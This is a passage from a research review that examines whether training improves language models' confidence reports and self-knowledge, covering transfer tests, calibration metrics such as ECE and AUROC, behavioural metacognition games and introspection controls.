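Such low accuracy makes this a weak test of transfer between languages. Park and colleagues note that a model may fail a translated question because it understands the language less well or has trouble producing the right keyword. They don't report English results for the same MKQA questions, so readers can't separate the effect of the language from that of the question set.

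### School science questions

ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice science questions, some of which need logical or mathematical reasoning. Park and colleagues tested only ESMA on it. The share of Yes replies in the table follows from their other figures.

| Model | Type 2 d′ | Accuracy | Says Yes | Raw alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.08 → 0.22 | 75% → 74% | 31% → 32% | 42% → 44% |
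| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.25 → 0.39 | 79% → 80% | 33% → 88% | 43% → 76% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.19 → 0.53 | 78% → 87% | 74% → 90% | 66% → 83% |

The improvement is consistent, but the reports still do little to help identify wrong answers. Even the 7B model, which has the highest d′ of the three, outputs Yes on about four fifths of its errors. All three trained models would have had higher raw alignment if they had always output Yes.

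The 3B model's gain is hard to interpret because its share of Yes replies rose so much. If the bell curves of confidence are as unequal as those Cacioli measured in other models, that rise alone could increase d′ by as much as about 0.28, twice the reported gain, or decrease it by as much as about 0.34. If it decreased d′, the real improvement is larger than the reported one. AUROC would resolve this, but Park and colleagues don't report it for any of their transfer tests.

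The two-question protocol is also less suitable for reasoning problems because, as Park and colleagues point out, it may not be clear whether a problem is solvable until the model tries to solve it. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* found that reasoning models asked about their confidence on mathematics problems tried to solve them first. Their reports looked well informed only because the models had done the task twice. The Qwen2.5 models that Park and colleagues tested avoid this problem because they answer the meta question with a single word, but newer reasoning models may not.

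### Training on several subjects

Steyvers and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train two larger models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, to state a numerical confidence with each answer. They made the training examples in four steps.

1. They sampled ten answers to each question at a temperature of 1. The share that matched the most common answer was the consistency score. For TriviaQA, GPT-4.1 first grouped answers with the same meaning.
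2. They looked up how often the most common answer was right among all questions with that consistency score. On MMLU-PRO, for example, a score of 8 out of 10 might correspond to an accuracy of only 35%.
3. They added a random number between −0.05 and 0.05 to this accuracy to get the target confidence.
4. They trained the model to give its own most common answer, followed by the target confidence.

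The model was trained on its own answers, so it learned no new facts, and GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy hardly changed. When Steyvers and colleagues skipped the second step and used the consistency score as the target, AUROC stayed about the same but ECE was 0.27 higher. The model therefore learned to rank its answers from the repeated samples and to state the right level of confidence from the graded answers. The random noise made little difference to either measure, but with it GPT-4.1-mini stated 81 different confidence values on TriviaQA, compared with 12 without it.

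The training questions came from TriviaQA, GSM8K and MMLU-PRO, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions from 14 fields. Steyvers and colleagues tested the models on new questions from these three sets and on three unfamiliar sets: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MetaMedQA (medical cases) and LegalBench (legal reasoning). In the table, the results for each familiar set come from a model trained only on that set, and the results for the unfamiliar sets come from a model trained on all three familiar ones.

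| Test set | GPT-4.1-mini ECE | GPT-4.1-mini AUROC | Llama ECE | Llama AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-PRO | 0.61 → 0.05 | 0.52 → 0.68 | 0.54 → 0.06 | 0.51 → 0.73 |
| GSM8K | 0.75 → 0.04 | 0.53 → 0.76 | 0.66 → 0.04 | 0.62 → 0.83 |
| TriviaQA | 0.41 → 0.08 | 0.75 → 0.83 | 0.27 → 0.11 | 0.73 → 0.74 |
| TruthfulQA (unfamiliar) | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.08 → 0.18 | 0.66 → 0.67 |
| MetaMedQA (unfamiliar) | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.27 → 0.09 | 0.54 → 0.71 |
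| LegalBench (unfamiliar) | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.34 → 0.08 | 0.60 → 0.64 |

On the familiar sets, training lowered GPT-4.1-mini's ECE by 0.57 on average (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.59) and raised its AUROC by 0.17 (0.14 to 0.20). On the unfamiliar sets, it lowered ECE by only 0.03 and raised AUROC by only 0.05.

The 0.57 fall in ECE overstates the benefit for ordinary questions. To get a more even spread of consistency scores, Steyvers and colleagues removed many of the questions that a model answered the same way all ten times. This lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini's most common answers from 54% to 31% on MMLU-PRO, from 46% to 23% on GSM8K and from 84% to 56% on TriviaQA. The untrained model stated about 90% confidence or more on all three, so it looked much more overconfident on these harder selections. If its average confidence had been the same on the full sets, its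 ECE would have started at roughly 0.35 rather than 0.62.

This objection matters less for ranking answers. After training, the confidence GPT-4.1-mini stated in a single reply separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as consistency across ten samples did. The AUROC was 0.68 for stated confidence and 0.71 for consistency on MMLU-PRO, 0.76 and 0.80 on GSM8K, and 0.83 and 0.79 on TriviaQA.

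On TruthfulQA, calibration worsened in both models even though AUROC rose. Training on questions selected for difficulty may have caused this by teaching the models confidence levels that are too low for a set they answer correctly about 80% of the time. If so, ESMA had a similar problem on NQ Open, where the ranking also improved but the threshold didn't suit the new questions.

Training on a single subject transferred less well. Training GPT-4.1-mini only on TriviaQA raised its AUROC by 0.02 on MMLU-PRO and by 0.10 on GSM8K, but its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 21% to 6%. Training it only on GSM8K lowered its AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.75 to 0.71. ESMA has so far used only TriviaQA for training, so a wider mix of questions may be the simplest way to improve its transfer.

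### Rating one answer and comparing two questions

Steyvers and colleagues also trained models on pairwise comparison, in which a model picks which of two questions it is more confident about. In training, the correct choice was the question with the higher consistency score.

The table shows how each kind of training changed GPT-4.1-mini's results on the three unfamiliar sets. ECE and AUROC measure its ratings of single answers, and the other two columns measure its comparisons. "Picks the question it gets right" covers only pairs in which the model answered exactly one question correctly. The values for training on both tasks are calculated from the published results.

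| Trained on | ECE | AUROC | Picks the more consistent question | Picks the question it gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | −0.03 | +0.05 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Comparisons | 0.00 | −0.02 | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| Both | −0.07 | +0.08 | +0.13 | about +0.09 |

Each kind of training improved its own task but not the other. After training on comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the ratings' AUROC ran from −0.04 to 0.01, so any benefit must have been tiny. After training on ratings, the model was slightly less likely to pick the more consistent question (−0.04 to −0.01). Steyvers and colleagues conclude that models learn the two tasks as separate routines, not as two ways of expressing one sense of uncertainty.

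However, these tests changed both the task and the subject. On familiar subjects, training on comparisons improved GPT-4.1-mini's ratings somewhat. AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.60 on MMLU-PRO, from 0.53 to 0.55 on GSM8K and from 0.75 to 0.78 on TriviaQA. For Llama, it rose from 0.51 to 0.55 on MMLU-PRO but fell on the other two datasets. Transfer between the tasks is unreliable, but these results don't rule it out.

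Training on both tasks gave GPT-4.1-mini the best results on both. Compared with training on ratings alone, it raised AUROC by 0.03 and lowered ECE by 0.04. Compared with training on comparisons alone, it raised the share of pairs in which the model picked the more consistent question from 0.67 to 0.73. Llama's ratings improved by similar amounts, but its comparisons became worse, with that share falling from 0.69 to 0.66.

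The model practised both tasks it was tested on, so the benefit of joint training is not strong evidence of a general skill. Steyvers and colleagues also don't say whether they kept the total amount of training equal, so some of the benefit may come from extra examples. A better test would use a judgement the model had never practised, such as when to decline a question.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, report an encouraging result on declining to answer, though they started with a different kind of comparison. They showed models two solutions to the same mathematics problem, along with the correct answer, and trained them to judge which reasoning was more trustworthy. A larger model provided the labels. The models then received ordinary mathematics training.

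Adding the comparison stage raised the 14-billion-weight model's F1 score for declining unanswerable or underspecified questions by 5.6 points. F1 combines the share of such questions the model declined with the share of its refusals that were justified. But a question that lacks necessary information is unanswerable for everyone, so a model can learn to spot it without learning about the limits of its own knowledge.

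*CALIBER* trains a model to state its confidence both before and after reasoning. When the two judgements are trained together, the confidence stated before reasoning can receive such a weak training signal that it collapses to a handful of values early in training and never recovers. To prevent this, the researchers train that judgement first and add the other later.

### Why some changes matter more than others

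ESMA's success with new questions and formats is compatible with the failure to transfer between ratings and comparisons, because switching between ratings and comparisons is a larger change. On FreebaseQA or under the "I don't know" prompt, the task is still to judge whether the model can answer one question, whereas the pairwise task requires comparing two questions.

The model also rated its confidence after answering, but compared two questions before answering either. If training on ratings had taught it to look for signs of error in an answer it had already written, that skill would not help with comparisons. Training a model to rate its confidence before answering and then testing it on comparisons would show how much the timing matters.

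Another finding may explain why ranking transfers better than the level of confidence. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They compared the predictions with each model's accuracy, meaning the probability it gave to the right option, and with its output consistency:

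consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the probabilities the model gives them. Consistency is 1 if one option has all the probability and 0 if all the options are equally likely. It doesn't depend on which option is right.

The predictions followed accuracy on questions close to the training data and consistency on more distant ones. For example, when Qwen3.5-9B learned from some medical topics and predicted its accuracy on others, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. In arithmetic, where the training and test topics were more similar, the correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The models learned to track consistency early in training, and this carried over to other datasets, but they learned to track accuracy later and only on questions close to the training data.

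A consistent answer is usually more likely to be right, so consistency can rank answers on an unfamiliar subject. But it doesn't show how likely they are to be right, because equally consistent answers can be right more often in one subject than in another. On Steyvers and colleagues' full question sets, the consistency of GPT-4.1-mini's answers had an ECE of 0.08 for TriviaQA and 0.29 for MMLU-PRO. Reliance on consistency would also explain why Yax and colleagues' trained models greatly overestimated their accuracy on many questions where they reliably chose the same wrong option.

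This explanation fits the results on TruthfulQA and NQ Open, but nobody has tested it on ESMA. Kale's work complicates it. Kale trained probes on models' internal activity in one domain and applied them in another. The probes transferred between similar datasets but gave no stable improvement across factual recall, logic and mathematics, which counts against a single signal that is equally useful in every domain.

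Improvements in the level of confidence can sometimes transfer too. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026), models that process images and text were trained to predict their own accuracy. This removed most of their overestimation, even on kinds of task left out of the training. Such transfer may work when the new tasks are about as hard as the training tasks.

### Long reasoning and tool use

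An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, often using tools, and it has to judge whether the whole task will succeed. Park and colleagues leave this setting for future work. The 2026 agent studies described here measure confidence on such tasks or train it on them directly, but none tests whether training on trivia questions helps.

The gains may transfer poorly. Even without tools, reasoning can make confidence less accurate. In *Beyond Calibration*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an ECE of 0.34 on logic problems before it attempted them and 0.47 afterwards. *Last Step Matters* (2026) measured agents' confidence during long tasks. Halfway through, their average confidence was 77%, but they went on to complete only 31% of the tasks. By the end, their average confidence had fallen to 65% and their ECE from 0.46 to 0.34. Early confidence also predicted failure only weakly, which matters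 because a warning is most useful before the agent has done most of the work.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools for gathering evidence made agents severely overconfident, while tools for verification helped keep their confidence realistic. An agent may treat finding some evidence as a sign that its answer is right. Training on TriviaQA gives a model no practice in judging outside evidence, because the model answers entirely from its own weights.

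Training on the agents' own tasks looks more promising. *The Confidence Dichotomy* used reinforcement learning to reward both correct results and accurate confidence, which improved calibration while keeping accuracy competitive. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) had agents state their confidence at every step and trained them using GRPO, with a proper scoring rule that scored each statement against the final outcome. This target differs from the correctness of the step itself, because a step can be correct in a task that later fails. The training gave weak agents a reliable early signal of success or failure in several environments.

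Other researchers leave the agent unchanged and train a separate program to estimate its chance of success. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) applies such a program to the record of an agent's steps and reports better calibration and discrimination on new tasks without retraining.

*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trains a companion model on mathematical reasoning and applies it to factual questions. The companion's advantage over reinforcement learning methods that train the model's own confidence was larger on the factual questions than in mathematics. The companion also worked on models it had not learned from, but less well when training had greatly changed their internal activity, as RLCR appeared to do. A separate estimator may therefore transfer better than a model's own reports, but developers would have to recheck it whenever they retrain the model.

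## Whether better confidence reports show self-knowledge

A program outside a model can learn to predict when the model will be right, so accurate confidence doesn't have to come from self-knowledge. The same doubt applies to a model's own reports. Park and colleagues claim that an ESMA model refers to its internal states when it answers the meta question. Their argument runs as follows:

1. After training, the model's Yes or No tracks whether its answer in a separate conversation is correct.
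2. Cues that any reader could find in the question don't explain this.
3. The model's reports therefore draw on its own knowledge of the answer.

The trivia results support the claim that the models' confidence reports track correctness. In the trained Qwen2.5 models, a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence report than a randomly chosen wrong one about three times out of four. It is much harder to show that no outside cue produces this result.

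### Cues that could replace self-knowledge

Three kinds of cue matter most. The first is question difficulty, which is how often people or models in general get a question wrong. A question about a minor treaty looks harder than one about a capital city, whoever is answering. The second is topic, since a model may have learned that it does better on films than on history. The third is familiar wording, which is names or phrases in the question that appeared often in the training data, whether or not the model learned the answer.

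People rely on such cues too. Park and colleagues describe an experiment by Rhodes and Castel in which people studied words in large or small print and said how confident they were of remembering them. They were more confident about the words in large print, but their confidence did not meaningfully correlate with what they later remembered.

Difficulty is a good guide to correctness, and a model could match ESMA's results with only a rough sense of it. If a model answered 68% of the easy-looking half of the questions correctly and 32% of the other half, saying Yes only to the easy-looking ones would give it a d′ of 0.94. The five models in the main ESMA comparison scored between 0.89 and 1.02.

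ESMA's gains also appeared on question sets outside the training data, which suggests that the model didn't rely only on tricks specific to TriviaQA. But obscure names and unusual topics make questions harder in any trivia set, so a model could use the same cues on the new sets.

### A test with invented facts

To rule out familiar wording as an explanation, Park and colleagues also measured d′ in the experiment that used invented facts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B for ten epochs on half of the direct questions and answers in the FictionalQA dataset, then ran ESMA on ordinary trivia. The model never practised the meta question on the invented facts.

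| Stage | Type 2 d′ | Accuracy | Raw alignment | Raw alignment if always No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning the facts | 0.23 | 1.45% | 76.18% | 98.55% |
| After learning the facts | 0.20 | 51.64% | 53.92% | 48.36% |
| After ESMA | 0.65 | 51.09% | 48.97% | 48.91% |

Learning the facts did not improve the model's reports about them, but ESMA raised d′ from 0.20 to 0.65. Park and colleagues conclude that ESMA links a model's reports to newly acquired knowledge.

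The design does deal well with two of the cues, difficulty and topic, provided the researchers chose the learned half at random, which they don't specify. Random selection would make the learned questions no easier than the others and spread both groups over the same topics, so neither cue could predict which facts the model had learned.

Familiar wording remains a possible cue, because the model learned the facts through the questions themselves. The paper doesn't state which questions the test used, but an accuracy near 50% suggests that the test included both halves, and that the model was mostly right on the half it had learned and mostly wrong on the other. If so, a model could separate right answers from wrong ones by recognising the questions it had trained on, without checking whether it could produce the answers. This is an inference from the design, and no published result shows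 that the model did this.

Researchers could separate recognition from knowledge by also training the model on the wording of the other half of the questions, equally often but without the answers. All the questions would then be equally familiar, but the model would know only half the answers. If d′ stayed at 0.65, recognition couldn't explain the result. A simpler but less complete check would be to teach the facts through articles about the events, so that the model first saw the questions during the test.

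The published scores raise a more basic problem. Raw alignment exceeds the score for always saying No by

share of questions right with Yes − share of questions wrong with Yes = 48.97% − 48.91% = 0.06%

Such a small difference with a d′ of 0.65 is possible only if the model almost never said Yes. The figures imply a hit rate of about 0.13% and a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%. In 10,000 questions, the model would say Yes to six or seven it got right and about one it got wrong. One more Yes to a question it got wrong would lower d′ by about 0.2.

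On these figures, the model denied knowing nearly all the invented facts, including the thousands per 10,000 that it answered correctly. It seems more likely that the model treats unfamiliar-sounding events as unknown than that it checks what it has learned. One of the figures could be a misprint, since a model with a d′ of 0.65 that answered Yes about half the time would have a raw alignment of about 63%. Until someone checks the replies or reports an AUROC, the rise in d′ is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

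Park and colleagues could not make the same measurement for reinforcement learning. When they applied PPO or GRPO to the model that had learned the invented facts, its accuracy on those facts fell almost to zero before its confidence reports measurably improved. They interpret this as forgetting, although a model that refused to answer would get the same score. In other experiments, however, GRPO harmed untrained abilities less than evolution strategies did, so the result may depend on the training settings.

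### Whether a model predicts itself better than another model can

A stronger test compares two predictors of the same model's success. Call the model that answers the questions M1. The researcher trains M1 to predict which of its own answers will be right, and trains a different model, M2, to predict M1's success from the same graded examples. The measure is

self-advantage = AUROC of M1's predictions about M1 − AUROC of M2's predictions about M1

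Both models can read the question, so both can use its difficulty, topic and wording. If M1 predicts itself better than M2 predicts it, M1 probably has information that M2 lacks.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran a test of this kind on models' behaviour rather than their correctness. For example, they asked a model to continue the sentence "Early in 1931, the", and it wrote "Kingdom of Nejd". In a separate conversation, they asked what the second character of its output would be if it were given the same prompt. The correct answer was "i". They also asked whether the model would give an even number or choose the option that brought in more money.

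Before fine-tuning, the models did little better than always guessing the most common reply. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised its average accuracy on new datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

Binder and colleagues then trained second models on the first models' behaviour, with the same number and mix of examples. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o is the more capable model. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to behave differently, its predictions followed its new behaviour. However, the models struggled to predict properties of long outputs such as stories, and the training did not help with related tasks.

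This is good evidence that a model can use information about its own outputs that another model can't easily learn from examples. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out internally what it would write and then identify the property it was asked about. But to report its confidence, a model that can predict it will answer "lignite" must also judge whether that answer is correct.

A model might estimate whether its answer is correct from how strongly it favours that answer over the others. Yax and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own accuracy relied on this kind of consistency when questions were far from their training data. This signal is private in the relevant sense, but it would miss errors that a model makes consistently.

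When the test is about correctness, an M2 with much more knowledge than M1 may be able to identify both the right answer and the mistakes that weaker models tend to make. It could then predict M1's errors better than M1 can, even if M1 has useful private information. A clear self-advantage would therefore be strong evidence of self-knowledge, while finding none would be weaker evidence against it.

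Park and colleagues don't report such a comparison for ESMA or for Kapoor and colleagues' calibration fine-tuning. They already have a suitable pair of models, since Qwen2.5 3B and Llama3.2 3B are similar in size and in trivia accuracy after ESMA. Training each model to predict the other's success would show how much of the confidence signal is specific to the model itself.

Other research on self-prediction reaches conflicting conclusions. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) introduces a benchmark for introspection and reports that leading models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning the way they would respond. It also finds that performance doesn't transfer easily across models or tasks. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested 21 open models on grammar and one other domain, and measured what a model knows by the probability it gives to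 a piece of text. It concludes that the models fail to introspect about their knowledge of language.

### Behaviour instead of reports

A model might produce a plausible statement about itself by imitating what people write about themselves, so Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted experiments designed for animals, which can't describe their confidence but can act on it. The paper, which appeared at ICLR 2026, covers models released between February 2024 and August 2025.

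In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a hard question or passes it to a teammate, aiming to get as many right answers as possible for the team. The prompt includes an earlier phase of the game that shows how often the teammate is right. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should keep the questions it can answer and pass on the others.

Ackerman measured each model's accuracy beforehand on 447 difficult science questions and 500 factual ones, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer format. Ackerman then compared whether the model had answered each question correctly with whether it chose to keep or delegate that question. To remove the influence of outside cues, the comparison included controls for topic, question length, the proportion of non-letter characters and, for the science questions, human difficulty ratings. For some models, the controls also included the model's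 own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

Many models still delegated more of the questions they had got wrong, but the effect was small. Across 17 models and four question sets, the highest partial correlation (the correlation left after allowing for the controls) was 0.3, which accounts for 9% of the remaining variation in the decisions. Replacing correctness with the uncertainty in the model's answer probabilities raised the highest value to nearly 0.5, which suggests that the decisions partly follow an internal signal. Newer models generally did better.

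Outside cues often predicted the decisions at least as well as the internal signal did. Some of these cues were misleading. For example, several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team was more accurate than either member alone, by 5.4 points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones.

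The controls reduce the effect of outside cues but don't remove it. A model's guess about what college-educated people know is a rough measure of difficulty, and any difficulty it misses can still look like self-knowledge. Ackerman acknowledges that some surface cues may remain and that companies may have trained models to expect failure on certain kinds of question.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate which answer it would give. The model sees a question it has answered before, but not its answer. The prompt states that the answer was wrong and asks for a different one. To change its answer reliably, the model has to work out what it said the first time. Models sometimes change answers for no clear reason, so a neutral version of the prompt claims that the response was lost and asks the model to choose again. The score is

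(change rate when told it was wrong − neutral change rate) / (100% − neutral change rate)

If a model changes 20% of its answers after the neutral prompt and 50% when told it was wrong, it scores 30/80, or 0.375. The best models scored about 0.5 out of a possible 1.

A model could also score above zero by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or making its choices noisier. Ackerman checked for each of these strategies in the multiple-choice tests. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini showed increases on both question sets that these strategies could not explain. The pattern of success differed from that in the Delegate Game, so sensing uncertainty and anticipating an answer may be separate abilities.

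### Two conditions for introspection

Even a report that depends on private information may not involve introspection in a strong sense. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets out two conditions for introspection. One is privileged access, meaning the report depends on internal states in a way that the input alone can't reproduce. The other is second-order computation, meaning the model represents something about its own states, such as "my answer was a guess". The paper does not test confidence reports, but its methods apply to them.

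Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues asked models to predict labels derived from their own internal activity. The labels described how strongly a model held both a stored fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, and a false alternative from the prompt, such as Rome. To re-examine this work, Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier that received only the input representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and had no access to the model's later processing.

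| Model | Label | Model's own prediction | Classifier using only the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Stored fact | 46% | 50% |
| | Alternative | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Stored fact | 48% | 57% |
| | Alternative | 42% | 50% |

The classifier did at least as well as the models, so the task didn't require privileged access. The same control would be easy to run on ESMA. A researcher would train a classifier on the words of trivia questions to predict which ones the model answers correctly. If the classifier also reached an AUROC of 75%, the model's reports could come entirely from features of the questions. If it stayed near 60%, the aspects of difficulty, topic and wording that a simple classifier can detect would be a much less likely explanation.

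Lindsey had altered the internal activity of Claude models to introduce a concept, and the models sometimes reported the interference. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues tested open models and added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with the concept but nobody directly altered its internal activity. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected real interference at rates above chance and gave very few false alarms on normal trials, but they often reported interference in the gaslight condition too. Even when they had a separate option for reporting manipulation through the prompt, they failed to tell the two apart. A general sensitivity to something unusual would explain their reports.

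Singh and colleagues also describe an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues that controls well for outside cues. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for imaginary people who gave random weights to features of flats, holidays and other goods. The models saw examples of the choices but never the weights. When the models were asked in a separate conversation how much each feature mattered, their reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices. Further training on accurate reports raised these correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 on new kinds of choice. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have worked them out from common sense, and models that hadn't been trained on the choices couldn't guess them.

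This shows that training can improve a model's reports about its own behaviour even when outside cues are useless. It doesn't show whether the model monitors its decisions or has stored facts about its preferences. Training that improves confidence reports could similarly teach the model facts about itself, such as "I am weak on sport", without teaching it to check whether it knows a particular answer.

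Second-order computation is even harder to establish. Suppose that reading a question strongly activates the word "lignite", and that strong activation of any answer makes "Yes" more likely. The report would then depend on the model's knowledge, even though the model would not need to represent that it knows the answer. Singh and colleagues would not count this as introspection in the strong sense, but it would still support the weaker claim that the report draws on what the model knows, the claim that matters most for ESMA.

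### Whether training exposes an existing signal

If a model already carries information about its correctness, training may only need to connect that information to its reports. Guo, Gu and colleagues present evidence for this in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (April 2026). They used GRPO, with the same reward as Damani and colleagues, to train a model to state its confidence after reasoning through factual questions.

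Training lowered ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy barely changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. A model that stated 35.8% confidence on every question would have scored 0.23, so the trained model's confidence must also have been higher, on average, for right answers than for wrong ones.

The researchers then used a logit lens to examine the model's internal activity at the point where it writes its confidence. This method converts the activity in each layer into the tokens the model would produce if processing stopped there. In the original model, most of the probability ended up on high confidence numbers whether the answer was right or wrong. After training, the later layers shifted probability towards low numbers for many wrong answers. The overall arrangement of the model's internal activity changed little, but activity at the confidence token became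 more clearly ordered from low to high confidence.

Guo and colleagues say these findings are consistent with training that sharpens a signal already present in the model. The small change in internal activity supports this, but it doesn't show directly that the original model's activity separated right answers from wrong ones. Kale's probes are more direct evidence because they predicted correctness from models' activity before the models answered. The token probabilities of the untrained Qwen2.5 1.5B also contained information that its Yes and No replies lacked.

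Not all training seems to work this way. When Guo and colleagues trained a model to mark uncertain steps during its reasoning, its later layers changed much more. Also, a probe that finds an earlier signal could just as easily be detecting a representation of question difficulty as a trace of a remembered answer. ESMA's gain is concentrated in a minority of weight changes, which is equally compatible with both.

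### Why cue-based confidence can still help a user

Liu and colleagues point out that confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones can help people decide when to rely on a model. The source of the confidence often doesn't matter for this purpose. Suppose a model answers 500 questions that look easy and 500 that look hard, and gets 90% of the first group and 30% of the second right. If it outputs Yes only for the easy-looking questions, a user can accept those answers, 90% of which are correct, and send the rest to an expert. Accepting every answer would give 60% accuracy.

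The user would still accept 50 wrong answers, because those questions don't look hard. A model that could detect its own missing knowledge might catch some of them. The difference also matters when the relationship between how easy a question looks and whether the model gets it right changes. If the user moves to a specialised field where the model gets only half of the easy-looking questions right, the model will keep answering Yes for them. The same can happen if a model loses some facts when developers retrain it, since questions about those facts look as easy as before.
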